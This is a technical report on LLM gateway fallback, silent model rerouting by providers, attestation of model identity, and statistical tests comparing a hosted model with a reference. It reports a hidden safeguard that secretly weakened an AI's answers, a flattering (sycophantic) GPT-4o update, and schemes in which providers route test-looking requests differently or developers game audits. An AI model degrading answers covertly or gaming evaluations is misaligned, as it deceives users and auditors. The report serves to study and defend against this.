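Anthropic allows a handover mid-answer when a classifier stops a streamed response. The substitute model receives the text written so far and continues from it, and a marker in the response shows where the models switch. The stream's opening message names the original model, so an application that reads only that name will record the wrong one. If the response isn't streamed, Anthropic leaves out the partial answer and the substitute starts over.

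### How much availability a second provider adds

Suppose the insurer has two providers and each is down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down at once 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.0025% of the time, or about 13 minutes a year.

Now suppose that a tenth of each provider's failures hit both at once, perhaps because they rent servers in the same data centre. These shared failures take up 0.05% of the time, and each provider is down separately for another 0.45%. The probability that both are down is about

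0.0005 + 0.0045² = 0.00052

so availability is about 99.95%, with some four and a half hours of outage a year. In general, if each provider is down a fraction *d* of the time and a fraction *s* is shared, both are down for about *s* + (*d* − *s*)². Shared failures account for nearly all of this outage. A third provider that suffered the same ones would save only about ten minutes a year.

The gateway is a shared point of failure. If it is down 0.1% of the time, availability can't exceed 99.9%, however many providers are behind it. Routes that share an address or account can also fail together. Traefik's example chain runs from GPT-4o to Mistral Large and then Mistral Small, but both Mistral routes use the same address and API key. An outage at Mistral or a blocked key would probably stop both. An order withdrawing a model, like the one for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, affects every route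 to that model.

Failures can also spread from one provider to the next. When the first goes down, all its traffic moves to the second, which may then reach its rate limit. An organisation that relies on a backup provider needs a rate limit there high enough for its full normal load, and should test the backup at that load.

The calculation also counts any answer as a success, even if it comes from a model that does the job badly.

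### What a substitute model inherits and loses

With most chat APIs, the application sends the whole conversation with each new message, so a gateway that forwards the same request to a substitute model also passes on the history. If the application stores the history with its first provider and sends only the latest message, the substitute won't receive the earlier conversation.

Pandey and Singh built *ContinuityBench* to measure whether the conversation history survives a switch between providers. They wrote 150 artificial conversations, each with a fact in the first message, such as a preference for Thai food, followed by unrelated talk and a final question about the fact. GPT-4o mini handled each conversation until the last question, when a simulated failure moved it to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over five runs, the system that forwarded the full history got the fact right in 744 of 750 failovers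 (99.2%), while the baseline never did.

That comparison is weak evidence about existing gateways. The baseline deletes the history by design and forwards only the user's last message, so the substitute could only have guessed. Pandey and Singh call this the industry standard, but they also write that LiteLLM forwards the identical request to the next provider and that Portkey, another gateway, retries with the same content. Both gateways should therefore preserve the history about as well as the system they recommend.

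The 99.2% result shows that one model can find a plainly stated fact in a conversation that another model began. The figure is less precise than 750 trials suggest, because all five runs used the same 150 conversations with temperature set to zero. Four runs had one miss each and the other had two, so a single conversation failing in every run could account for five of the six misses. The test also left out streamed answers and conversations with more than one failure.

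An earlier version of the system kept conversation histories in a shared store, which worked well with five simultaneous conversations. With 100, it preserved only about 28% of contexts, because it mixed up the histories and sent the substitute model fragments of other conversations. Every request still returned HTTP 200, the code for success. At an insurer, such a mix-up could put one customer's medical details into another customer's claim. A gateway that stores no histories and relies on the application to send them avoids this risk.

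A fallback model that receives the conversation history can see what the first model concluded but may not see the reasoning behind it. Many models now write private reasoning before they answer and return it in a form that only certain models can read. When a conversation moves from Claude Fable 5.2 to any other model, the API drops that reasoning and the request still succeeds, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. LiteLLM likewise removes encrypted reasoning that the next provider can't decrypt, and keeps a readable summary in some cases. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* advises applications to keep sending the full conversation anyway, since the reasoning is permanently lost only if the application deletes it.

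Another model's earlier answers can also change how well the substitute performs. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), from the bank NatWest and University College London, measured this with nine models in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*. One model wrote every turn of a conversation except the last, and another wrote the last. They compared the result with the second model's score when it wrote the whole conversation, using 200 conversations for each of two tests.

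On a test of following instructions that accumulate over three turns, switching models changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 did about 8 points worse after GPT-5 nano had written the earlier turns, and GPT-5 nano did 13 points better after Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written them. Part of that gain comes from Sonnet's good work on the first two turns, since the score covers the instructions from all three. Of the 72 possible switches, 18 had a statistically significant effect, while chance alone would produce about four.

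The other test asked questions about a passage that stayed in the conversation throughout, and the effects were smaller, up to about 4 points on a 100-point scale. Khraishi and colleagues think the second model sometimes stayed consistent with earlier answers when it should have gone back to the passage. An employee who switches models for a fresh opinion may therefore get the first model's mistake again.

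Tool calls can also cause errors, because the gateway has to translate them between formats. *FailureAtlas* describes a LiteLLM bug, since fixed, that gave the same index number to every tool call in a streamed answer. If the model asked to open two files at once, the application joined the two requests into one piece of invalid data. The error appeared only on the next turn, so developers tended to look for the cause in the wrong place.

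A retry can also repeat tool calls that the first model already completed. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* warns that a retry after a refusal will in some cases run the provider's own tools again and bill for them twice. A repeated web search costs little. But if the insurer's assistant has a tool that pays claims, a repeated call could pay the same customer twice, so the tool should use a unique claim number to check whether the claim has already been paid.

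Switching also discards the prompt cache. Anthropic keeps a separate cache for each model, so the substitute has to process the entire conversation again. This makes the first answer after a switch slower and more expensive, especially in a long conversation. For most Claude models, Anthropic refunds the extra caching cost when the switch follows a refusal. After a switch, Anthropic's API keeps sending the conversation to the substitute for about an hour when it can, so the customer doesn't pay for the same refusal on every turn.

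A gateway can rewrite the model name and replace the API key, but it leaves the insurer's standing instructions unchanged. The insurer may have spent weeks adjusting them until one model reliably returned, say, only a claim number. If the substitute model puts a polite sentence before the number, the insurer's software may be unable to read the reply. Separate instructions for each model would help, but someone would have to maintain and test every version.

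Fallback can also change which requests are refused. Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to its capability, so a request that one Claude model refuses may be acceptable for a weaker one. That reasoning doesn't apply when a chain sends refused requests to another company's model, as LiteLLM's content-policy fallbacks can. Such a chain refuses a request only if every model in it does. An organisation should decide deliberately whether a refusal ends the request, rather than apply its general rule for errors.

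Past evaluations of the first model don't cover the substitute. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the British government's AI Security Institute, lets testers name the fallback models for a run, so they can test Claude together with the models that will answer after a refusal. Khraishi and colleagues recommend replaying old conversations through each possible substitute before allowing a switch, and recording which model wrote each turn. For the insurer, a few hundred past claims conversations would probably be enough to reveal the larger problems.

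## What a provider's own labels reveal about the model that answered

An insurer that wants to record which model wrote each answer usually has only the labels in the reply as evidence. The most useful label is the returned model name, which OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* defines as the model used for the reply. This name can differ from the one in the request. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) warns that usage records based on the requested name will be wrong whenever a fallback model answers.

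A gateway can add its own labels, such as HTTP headers (lines of information sent ahead of the reply) that name the deployment it used. These help engineers trace faults. Some gateways also fill in the provider's usual fields. The reply format in *Chat Completions*, from TrueFoundry, another gateway company, has `model` and `system_fingerprint` fields. As with any label that passes through a gateway, their values may be the gateway's own.

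### Aliases and snapshots

Even an accurate model name can fail to identify the specific version that answered. An alias is a general name that the provider may point at a new version at any time. OpenAI's `chat-latest` points to the newest model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company updated it on 24 November 2026. An application that used this name the day before and the day after could have reached two different versions with no change to its own code.

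A snapshot, such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, is a name meant to stay on one version. The alias `gpt-4o` pointed to this snapshot for a time. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user asked when that had started, and a reply listed where each alias pointed but gave no start dates. An organisation that logged only the alias may therefore be unable to tell later which version it used.

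A model name's form doesn't always show whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. Anthropic's `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, but `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a fixed snapshot. Anthropic changed its naming with the 4.6 generation, and notes that people often mistake the newer names for aliases.

Two customers can also get different models from the same alias on the same day. OpenAI offers specialised security models to customers it has vetted, and its *Cybersecurity checks* states that the model behind an alias can depend on what the customer has approval to use.

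A snapshot name doesn't identify the full serving configuration. In 2025 Anthropic promised that snapshots with the same date were identical on every cloud platform and would not change. That promise can only refer to the model itself, because the rest of the configuration varies. The same weights may run on different chips and software and behind different safety filters. For example, Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier on its own platform before the cloud companies had the update.

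### The system_fingerprint field

OpenAI once offered a more detailed label, `system_fingerprint`, which it added in November 2023. This was a short code for the backend configuration that produced a reply. OpenAI (2023) expected changes on its side to alter the code a few times a year. If the code, the random seed and the other settings all matched, two replies would mostly be identical. A developer who got a different answer could check the code to see whether something had changed at OpenAI.

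By 2026 the code was changing far too often for that. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 values between 11 March and 10 May 2026. They sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names in batches of 100, about two batches a day for each name. They kept the seed, temperature, account and IP address the same, so any variation had to come from OpenAI.

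| Requested name | Different values in 11,600 replies | Share of replies with the commonest value |
|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` | 37 | 18.8% |
| `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | 77 | 14.8% |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | 129 | 10.2% |
| `gpt-4o` | 137 | 10.4% |
| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | 163 | 8.4% |
| `gpt-4.1` | 223 | 7.2% |

Even the steadiest snapshot returned 37 different values. Two of its replies picked at random from the two months had less than a 19% chance of sharing a value. A developer who treated each new value as a warning would have been warned almost constantly.

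The values carried some information about the model. The alias `gpt-4o` and the August 2024 snapshot shared 121 values, about 88% of the alias's values and 94% of the snapshot's. This fits OpenAI's documentation, which had the alias pointing to that snapshot at the time. Likewise, `gpt-4.1` and its dated snapshot shared 156 values, 70% of the alias's and 96% of the snapshot's. The other two GPT-4o snapshots shared no values with each other or with any other name. The field could therefore have helped a customer guess where an alias pointed, if OpenAI filled it in honestly.

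These percentages count distinct values, not replies. The `gpt-4.1` alias returned 67 values that never appeared under its snapshot, but these may be rare values that the snapshot would also have returned in a longer test.

A new value probably means that something in the backend differed, but it doesn't show that the weights changed. A large provider runs many groups of servers. If 40 groups hold identical weights but differ slightly in software or hardware, and each has its own code, a customer will see 40 codes without any change to the model. Ristea and Mavroudis list weights, software and hardware among the possible causes, and OpenAI has not published enough about the field to tell them apart. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the field can't serve as a stable reference, which would always identify the same system. The figures support this, but they don't show how often the answers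 changed.

vLLM, an open-source serving program that many providers use to run open-weight models, builds such a code by default from its version number, the way it has divided the model among chips, and the first eight characters of a hash of its configuration. The configuration includes the model's identity and quantisation settings. If a provider moves Llama 3.3 70B from four chips to eight or upgrades vLLM, the code changes even though the weights stay the same.

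An unchanged code is also weak evidence that the weights stayed the same. vLLM hashes the configuration, not the weights, so a provider that put different weights under the same name might well get the same code. The provider can also replace the code with any text it likes, or leave it out.

OpenAI is now phasing out the `system_fingerprint` field. Its current reference page marks both the field and the seed setting as deprecated, and the page's sample reply from GPT-6.2 Astra omits the field. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, OpenAI's newer Responses API omits it too, so customers of that API have only the model name to go by.

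### When a safety check changes the model

Providers sometimes send a request to a different model on purpose. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. They also rerouted suspected distillation, in which somebody collects a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic reported that rerouting occurred in less than 5% of sessions on average.

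That average covers large differences between customers. The classifiers initially blocked almost all biology questions, so a biology lab would have reached Fable 5 for very little of its work, while a firm that drafts leases might never have noticed the safeguard. The share also changed over time. After the withdrawal in June, Anthropic brought the model back with a new cybersecurity classifier that flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that a retrained classifier had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing. A customer who requested `claude-fable-5` all summer could have received quite different proportions of Fable and Opus answers from month to month.

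The present rules send biology and chemistry requests to Opus 5 and offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. If an employee of the insurer asks for a claim summary and attaches a toxicology report, the report could trigger the switch even though the question was harmless. Opus 5 has similar safeguards, and according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company is refining them partly by considering how far it trusts the account. Two customers who send the same text may therefore get answers from different models.

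Anthropic's apps notify users of these switches and label each answer with the name of the model that wrote it. If users turn automatic switching off, a blocked request pauses the conversation. On the API, Anthropic switches models only if the customer has opted in, and the marker at the switch also gives the reason. If later turns go straight to the substitute, their replies have no marker because no switch took place during them. An application can still detect the substitute from the returned model name and from `usage.iterations`, which lists the API's attempts at that request.

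In its system card for Fable 5, a 319-page safety document, Anthropic disclosed that one of the launch safeguards would weaken the model's answers, without notice, when requests concerned cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. Fortune (2026) reported that a backlash from researchers and developers began within hours of the release. Anthropic soon apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", according to a Wired report cited in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. It promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 instead.

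Customers could not have detected the original safeguard from any model name, because Fable 5 did write the weakened answers, so `claude-fable-5` was the correct label. Customers who care about an answer's quality as well as its origin also need to know about such interventions.

### OpenAI's safety routing

OpenAI had faced similar complaints a year earlier. Its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced on 2 September 2025 that ChatGPT would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Later that month, users noticed that some of their messages to GPT-4o were going to a different model. lex-au's *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* dates the discovery to 27 September, when technical data from the app showed messages going to an undocumented model called `gpt-5-chat-safety`.

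Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the next day that the company was testing a new safety router. In the statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, he wrote that the system switched models for individual messages on sensitive and emotional topics, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. He did not say what share of messages was affected. The Decoder pointed out that the early September announcement had described a safeguard for "acute distress", a much narrower trigger.

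Letting users ask ChatGPT which model is active is a poor form of disclosure, because they have to suspect a switch first. The router also chose a model for each message, so the question might have gone to a different model from the one that wrote the answer the user was asking about.

In February 2026 OpenAI began rerouting some requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to the less capable GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, it did so when automated monitors found signs of suspicious cybersecurity activity. The company expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gave no number. Many of the checks applied to whole accounts, so a developer's harmless request could go to GPT-5.2 because of the account's earlier requests.

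In one case, the model name in the reply revealed a switch, but only to people who checked it. *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a forum post, describes a user who had selected the newer model and noticed one afternoon that it had become slower and felt different. After turning on detailed logs, the user found `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11` as the model in the reply. OpenAI had put a notice in a test version of its command-line tool and planned to add one to its other products within days.

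OpenAI has since moved towards asking users before switching models. With GPT-5.6, it held suspicious requests for an additional check and let users choose to retry them on a weaker model. It promised that this control would not switch models silently. For its API, OpenAI's current guidance describes a `cyber_policy` error or a temporary loss of access. A customer who receives an error knows that the model didn't answer.

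### Requests that reach the wrong servers

A provider can also misroute requests without knowing it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes a bug that, from 5 August, sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer prompts, which made the answers worse. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers made the misrouting much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

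Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. A customer who compared Anthropic's own API with Vertex AI that weekend might have concluded that the two were serving different models.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted. Even a low error rate can affect many people if they send a lot of messages. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 messages would have about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted (1 − 0.992^45). But the messages weren't independent, because a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there, so some users got a long run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong.

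The misrouted requests still went to Sonnet 4, so a correct model name would not have revealed the problem. Nor would it have revealed two other bugs that Anthropic found during the investigation. Both interfered with how the software picked tokens, and one occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

Anthropic took weeks to find the cause, even with full access to its own servers. Its evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Customers learned of the investigation from *Model output quality* (2025), an incident report on Anthropic's status page. The report linked to the full explanation on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared.

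### How much to tell the customer

Providers have good reasons to reroute some requests. Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus is far more useful than a refusal, and that broad classifiers let it release Fable 5 earlier than precise ones would have, by weeks or months. It deliberately set the classifiers to catch some probably harmless requests. This "safety margin" also limits the damage from jailbreaks, because a trick that gets a request slightly past the classifier usually unlocks only something harmless.

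Capacity is the other common reason. According to OpenAI's *Model release notes*, paying ChatGPT users who reach their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking get the smaller GPT-5.4 mini so that they can keep working. Anthropic states in its account of the 2025 bugs that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, but customers have no label to check this against.

Most of the complaints were about secrecy and the loss of choice. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one user who complained of "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers". For businesses the problem is more practical, because if the insurer's engineers don't know that Opus wrote a bad answer, they may spend a day rewriting instructions for Fable.

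Anthropic gives notice when it blocks requests about cyberattacks and dangerous biology, even though a notice helps attackers find out exactly what a classifier blocks, which is the best argument for secrecy. Attackers could do the most harm in those areas, so it is hard to see why requests about AI development needed more secrecy. Anthropic's developer documentation describes the AI development category as requests that could help build competing models, which its commercial terms restrict. A safeguard that also protects the provider's business needs more disclosure than one that doesn't. Willison welcomed the change to a visible fallback but wanted Anthropic to drop the category altogether.

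A provider's notice may still not reach a customer who connects through a gateway. If the gateway converts Anthropic's reply into another company's format, that format may have no field for the fallback marker or the list of attempts.

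## What an attestation of model identity would have to prove

An attestation is signed evidence about the software or model that produced a result, and an outsider can check it. For a hosted model, it would have to support a statement such as "Llama 3.3 70B answered this question". That statement combines several claims, and any one of them can be false while the rest are true.

### The claims behind a model name

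Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, write a provider's claim as

*C* = (*m*, *ν*, *q*, *φ*, *E*)

where *m* is the model family, *ν* the version, *q* the numerical precision, *φ* the serving parameters and *E* the behaviour of the API, such as the format of tool calls.

An attestation would have to prove the model's family, version, precision and settings. The family is wrong if a provider charges for Llama but runs a cheaper model from another maker. A wrong version is harder to notice. In April 2025, an OpenAI training update made GPT-4o flatter its users, and the company withdrew the update within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that the name stayed GPT-4o throughout, so users couldn't tell which version they had. The precision is wrong if the provider serves the correct version at 4 bits after promising 16.

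Serving parameters can change without any change to the model. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium because the interface seemed to freeze while the model was thinking. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the API and the weights were unaffected. API behaviour can also fail independently of the model, as when the LiteLLM bug gave every streamed tool call the same index number and made correct output invalid.

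An attestation would also have to cover the system prompt and filters. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to make answers shorter. Together with other prompt changes, it made Claude worse at coding, and the company removed it four days later. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so a hash of the weights would presumably be identical for both, but Fable 5's filters hand over some requests that Mythos 5 would answer.

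These claims all describe a service, but an insurer that wants to know what produced a particular answer also needs evidence about that request. Suppose its gateway cuts the last ten pages from a claims file to save tokens. The promised model would then answer a different request from the one the insurer sent. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes adding to each API reply a signature that covers a hash of the request the client sent. The scheme can also record which fields the request left out, so that no one can add them unnoticed in transit. A trusted gateway may still change the request if it signs a record of the change.

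The answer has to be complete as well, because a dropped connection can cut off an important condition. For streamed answers, Guan's design hashes each piece of text with its position to get *H*ᵢ, and then combines the hashes in a chain:

chainᵢ = SHA-256(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ *H*ᵢ)

where ‖ means joining two values end to end. The chain starts from the hash of the request, which ties the answer to the question. Adding, dropping or reordering a piece changes the final value, and an answer that ends without a final signature is incomplete.

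A genuine answer can also be old. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists reusing stored answers to earlier, similar requests as one way a provider could save money. The right model wrote such an answer with the right settings, but perhaps a week ago and for somebody else. The usual protection is a nonce, an unpredictable number that the client sends with its request and the signer has to include in the signature, so a signature made before the request can't be reused.

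Finally, an attestation would have to prove that the request took a permitted route. The insurer breaks its residency rule if a customer's medical letter goes to a US server, even if that server runs exactly the promised Llama. A gateway might also switch to an approved backup while the first choice is working normally. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) therefore proposes a gateway that switches only after a failure that the gateway's customer has authorised as a reason to switch, and that signs a record of what it did.

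*Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) proposes a "route receipt" with fields for the requested and actual model, fallback, region and safety handling. Schmalbach checked the documentation of eight platforms and serving programs in April 2026. All of them exposed some relevant facts, but none offered a portable record of the full route for each answer.

### How close the match has to be

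The same weights can give slightly different answers on different hardware, so an identity claim needs a tolerance. Zhou and colleagues require that, for every input *x* in an agreed workload,

*D*(*S*(*x*), *M*\*(*x*)) ≤ *ε*

Here *S*(*x*) is the distribution of answers from the service, *M*\*(*x*) is the distribution from the model the customer contracted for, and *D* is an agreed measure of the distance between them. The tolerance *ε* allows for harmless numerical differences. Because a provider could meet this first condition and still overcharge, a separate condition requires the bill to match the published price of the tokens the service actually used, including hidden reasoning tokens.

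*ε* is difficult to set. If it is too large, a 4-bit copy passes as the 16-bit original, and if it is too small, honest providers fail because they use different chips. Song's proof system has a similar trade-off. Its default thresholds would accept an answer with just under half of its tokens generated by another model. According to Song, a provider could save up to half of the computing cost by mixing models this way, though it would have to keep both loaded. Lowering the thresholds from 50% to 10% would make each proof about 6.6 times as expensive.

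### Five kinds of deviation

Wu, Ying and colleagues distinguish five ways in which a service can depart from its description:

- Operational difference: an honest provider runs the right weights, but its software, settings or numerical methods differ from the reference.
- Undisclosed quantisation: the provider serves the model at a lower precision without making this clear.
- Intermittent degradation: most requests reach a faithful copy, but a few reach a much worse one.
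- Substitution with false metadata: a different model or version answers under the requested name.
- Selective routing: the provider sends requests that look like tests to the real model and other requests to a cheaper one.

A customer who sees only text may be able to tell that the answers differ from the reference, but can't reliably tell which component changed or whether anyone intended the change. A failed test alone is therefore not enough to support an accusation of fraud.

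A short test can easily miss intermittent degradation that a long task is likely to encounter. Suppose each request independently has a 5% chance of reaching a bad server. A test of 20 requests has a 36% chance of never reaching that server (0.95²⁰), while an AI agent that makes 50 requests to finish a job has a 92% chance of reaching it at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

A provider can defeat any fixed set of test questions by routing selectively. If the questions are public, the provider only has to compare each request with a list. Secret questions work for longer, but the provider sees each one as it arrives and may learn to recognise similar ones. Evidence attached to every answer would avoid this problem, because the provider would have to supply it for ordinary requests too.

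Providers can treat requests they recognise differently for reasons other than cheating on a test. For example, a hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 weakened some answers while the model name stayed correct. According to WinBuzzer (2026), researchers objected that this could distort their evaluations.

### Whether a name keeps its meaning

Even a correct attestation today is little help in interpreting last month's test results unless the model name led to the same configuration then. A name has what Ristea and Mavroudis call referential stability if it leads to one configuration throughout a stated context, such as a period, a country or a group of customers. In their notation, *r*(*i*; *c*) is the configuration that name *i* leads to on occasion *c*, and the name is stable over context *C* if *r*(*i*; *c*) is the same for every *c* in *C*. A model name could be stable for German customers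 during June but not for all of Europe, or for the whole year.

Software developers have long used names with this property. Git, a system for tracking versions of code, names each saved version by a hash of its content, so the name can't later refer to different content. Git also allows readable tags such as "release 2", which stay fixed only if nobody moves them. A dated model snapshot is like a tag, because its stability depends on the provider's promise.

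A safety evaluation can't be tied to the system it tested if the model's name isn't stable. Suppose an auditor finds in March that a model refuses 98% of requests for help with insurance fraud. Anyone who relies on this result in June assumes both that it was right and that the name still refers to the same configuration. If the configuration has changed, Ristea and Mavroudis call the finding "unbound". It may be true of the March system, but nobody can identify that system any more. If a second auditor measures 90% in June, the name alone isn't enough to tell whether the first auditor made a mistake, the methods differ, or the model has changed.

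Regulators ran into this problem with xAI's model Grok. After reports in late December 2025 that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, the European Commission opened proceedings and a group of US state attorneys general demanded changes. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI deployed as the remedy. An audit before release has the same weakness, because the auditor needs some way to confirm that the public later gets the system that passed.

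Under the definition, a name is unstable only if the configurations are "materially different", so somebody has to decide which differences matter. If even small differences counted, hardly any large service would have a stable name, judging by how often OpenAI's `system_fingerprint` values changed. An auditor could reasonably ignore a change of chips but require a new test after a change of filter.

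### Who vouches for whom

*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, gives standard names to the parties in an attestation. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks this evidence, and the relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the machine. In the insurer's case, the provider's server would be the attester and the insurer the relying party. The verifier could be an auditing firm or the insurer's own software.

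The verifier depends on two other parties. An endorser, usually the chip maker, vouches for the hardware's ability to measure and sign correctly. A reference value provider supplies the values the verifier should expect. For example, if the evidence shows that a server loaded a file whose hash begins 7c3e, the verifier needs a reference value to tell whether that is the right file.

One company can have several of these roles. If Anthropic attested its own servers, it would probably also supply the reference values for Claude, so the insurer would be comparing Anthropic's evidence with values that Anthropic itself supplied.

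A fresh signature can also cover old measurements. A server might hash its weights when it starts on Monday and sign that hash with a new nonce on Friday. The nonce proves only that the server signed the hash on Friday. The verifier has to trust that the server's software didn't replace the weights in between, which is one reason the evidence must cover the software too.

### What a hash of secret weights can show

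For an open-weight model, anyone can produce the reference value by downloading the published file and hashing it. Quantisation complicates this, because a 4-bit copy has a different hash from the 16-bit original. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) quantise the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that can sign a report of what it did. The report links the two hashes, so a verifier can accept the smaller file as a quantised copy of the original.

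Nobody outside the company can independently hash a closed-weight model, so outsiders can only compare the hashes the provider reports. If the provider reports the same hash in March and June, and the evidence is sound, the weights haven't changed. That would help an auditor judge whether an old result still applies, but it wouldn't show that the model performs well or that it is the one advertised. A provider could serve a small, cheap model under the flagship's name from the first day and report the same hash every time.

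Someone the customer trusts therefore has to link the hash to a name or a test result. Anthropic could publish a signed statement that 7c3e is the hash of Claude Fable 5, which would help a customer who trusts Anthropic but not a reseller. A customer who doesn't trust Anthropic would need someone else to provide the link.

*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, October 2026) proposed a way to show that a running model is the same one that was tested. The developer loads a secret file into a trusted execution environment (TEE) running test software that anyone can inspect. The software hashes the file, runs the tests and produces a signed certificate with the hash, the test settings and the results. For a language model, the file would be the weights, and the result might be a score for resisting prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document take over the model. Later, an open-source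 server in another TEE hashes the weights it loads and includes the hash in its own attestation evidence. If the two hashes match, the customer knows that the running model is the one that got that score, and the weights stay secret.

A score doesn't prove which model produced it, because many models could reach the same score. The certificate also covers only the weights, so the deployed service could behave differently from the tested model if its system prompt or filters change.

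Imamura warns that a developer could run many audits and disclose only the favourable ones. If a model's score varies around 80 with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten runs will average about 83. Customers should therefore specify the test settings themselves, although a developer who knows the settings can still repeat the test. The settings are public in Imamura's design, so a developer might also train the model for the test. Schnabl and colleagues keep the test data secret from the model's provider, which seems better for this purpose.

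TEEs are also vulnerable to physical attacks. Imamura cites one that extracts signing keys with equipment costing less than $1,000, and recommends that a neutral party such as a cloud company host the audit. But the large cloud companies also sell AI models, so they may not be neutral about a competitor's score.

Imamura has built only a small part of the system, a prototype that checks Python code for security flaws. The language-model version is a sketch. Schnabl and colleagues ran a 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B language model in a similar design that also signs each answer together with the prompt, the model's hash and its audit result. It produced 1.84 tokens a second on CPUs, compared with 202 for a 16-bit version on an unprotected GPU. They expect protected GPUs to close most of this gap.

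### Matching claims to evidence

Four kinds of evidence could support the claims in a model name. Output tests compare answers with those from a trusted reference. Trusted hardware reports which software and weights a server loaded. A gateway receipt is a signed record of a request, its route and its answer. Checks on the model's calculation either repeat it or use a cryptographic proof, which a customer can verify without seeing the weights.

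Output tests are the only method here that customers of a closed-weight model can use without help. Zhou and colleagues found no hardware or cryptographic protection that customers could adopt on their own against a provider. Recomputation requires the weights, the full prompt and the random seed, and relying on a gateway receipt requires trusting the gateway that signs it.

The table shows what each kind of evidence could establish if it works as designed and the verifier has the right reference values. "If covered" means the evidence must explicitly include that part of the service.

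| Claim | Output tests | Trusted hardware | Gateway receipts | Recomputation or proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model family | Statistical evidence | Yes | Provider's word only | Yes |
| Version | Statistical evidence | Yes | Provider's word only | Yes |
| Precision | A difference, not its cause | Yes | Provider's word only | Yes |
| Serving parameters | A difference, not its cause | If covered | Settings sent, not settings used | If covered |
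| API behaviour | Yes, for the functions tested | If covered | Gateway's own changes only | If covered |
| System prompt and filters | A difference, not its cause | If covered | Gateway's own only | If covered |
| This request | No | If the server signs it | Yes | Yes |
| This complete answer | No | If the server signs it | Yes | Yes |
| Freshness | No | With a nonce | With a nonce | With a nonce |
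| Route | No | Final server only | Yes, as far as the provider | No |

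## Comparing a hosted model's outputs with a trusted reference

An output test needs only answers from the provider. The customer sends the same prompts to the hosted endpoint and to a trusted reference, which is a copy or endpoint of the model that the customer has good reason to believe is authentic. For Llama 3.3 70B, the reference could be Meta's published weights running on rented hardware.

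Even identical models give varying answers, so the customer has to test whether the probability distribution of the reference's answers, *P*, is the same as that of the endpoint's answers, *Q*. Statisticians call this a two-sample problem. The test assumes that *P* = *Q* and rejects that assumption if the samples differ by more than chance would plausibly explain.

A test's false-alarm rate, usually set at 5%, is how often it rejects an endpoint that matches the reference. Its power is how often it rejects one that doesn't. If a test has only 10% power against an 8-bit copy, a pass is almost no evidence that the provider is serving the 16-bit model. The endpoint and the reference also have to use the same temperature and other sampling settings, or the test may only be detecting different settings.

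### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the samples using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It requires a kernel, a function that scores how similar two answers to the same prompt are. Their preferred kernel counts the positions where both answers have the same token:

*k*(*y*, *y*′) = Σᵢ 1{*y*ᵢ = *y*′ᵢ}

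If each word counts as one token, "Yes it is" and "Yes it does" score 2. "Yes it is" and "It is covered" score 0 because the two words they share are in different positions.

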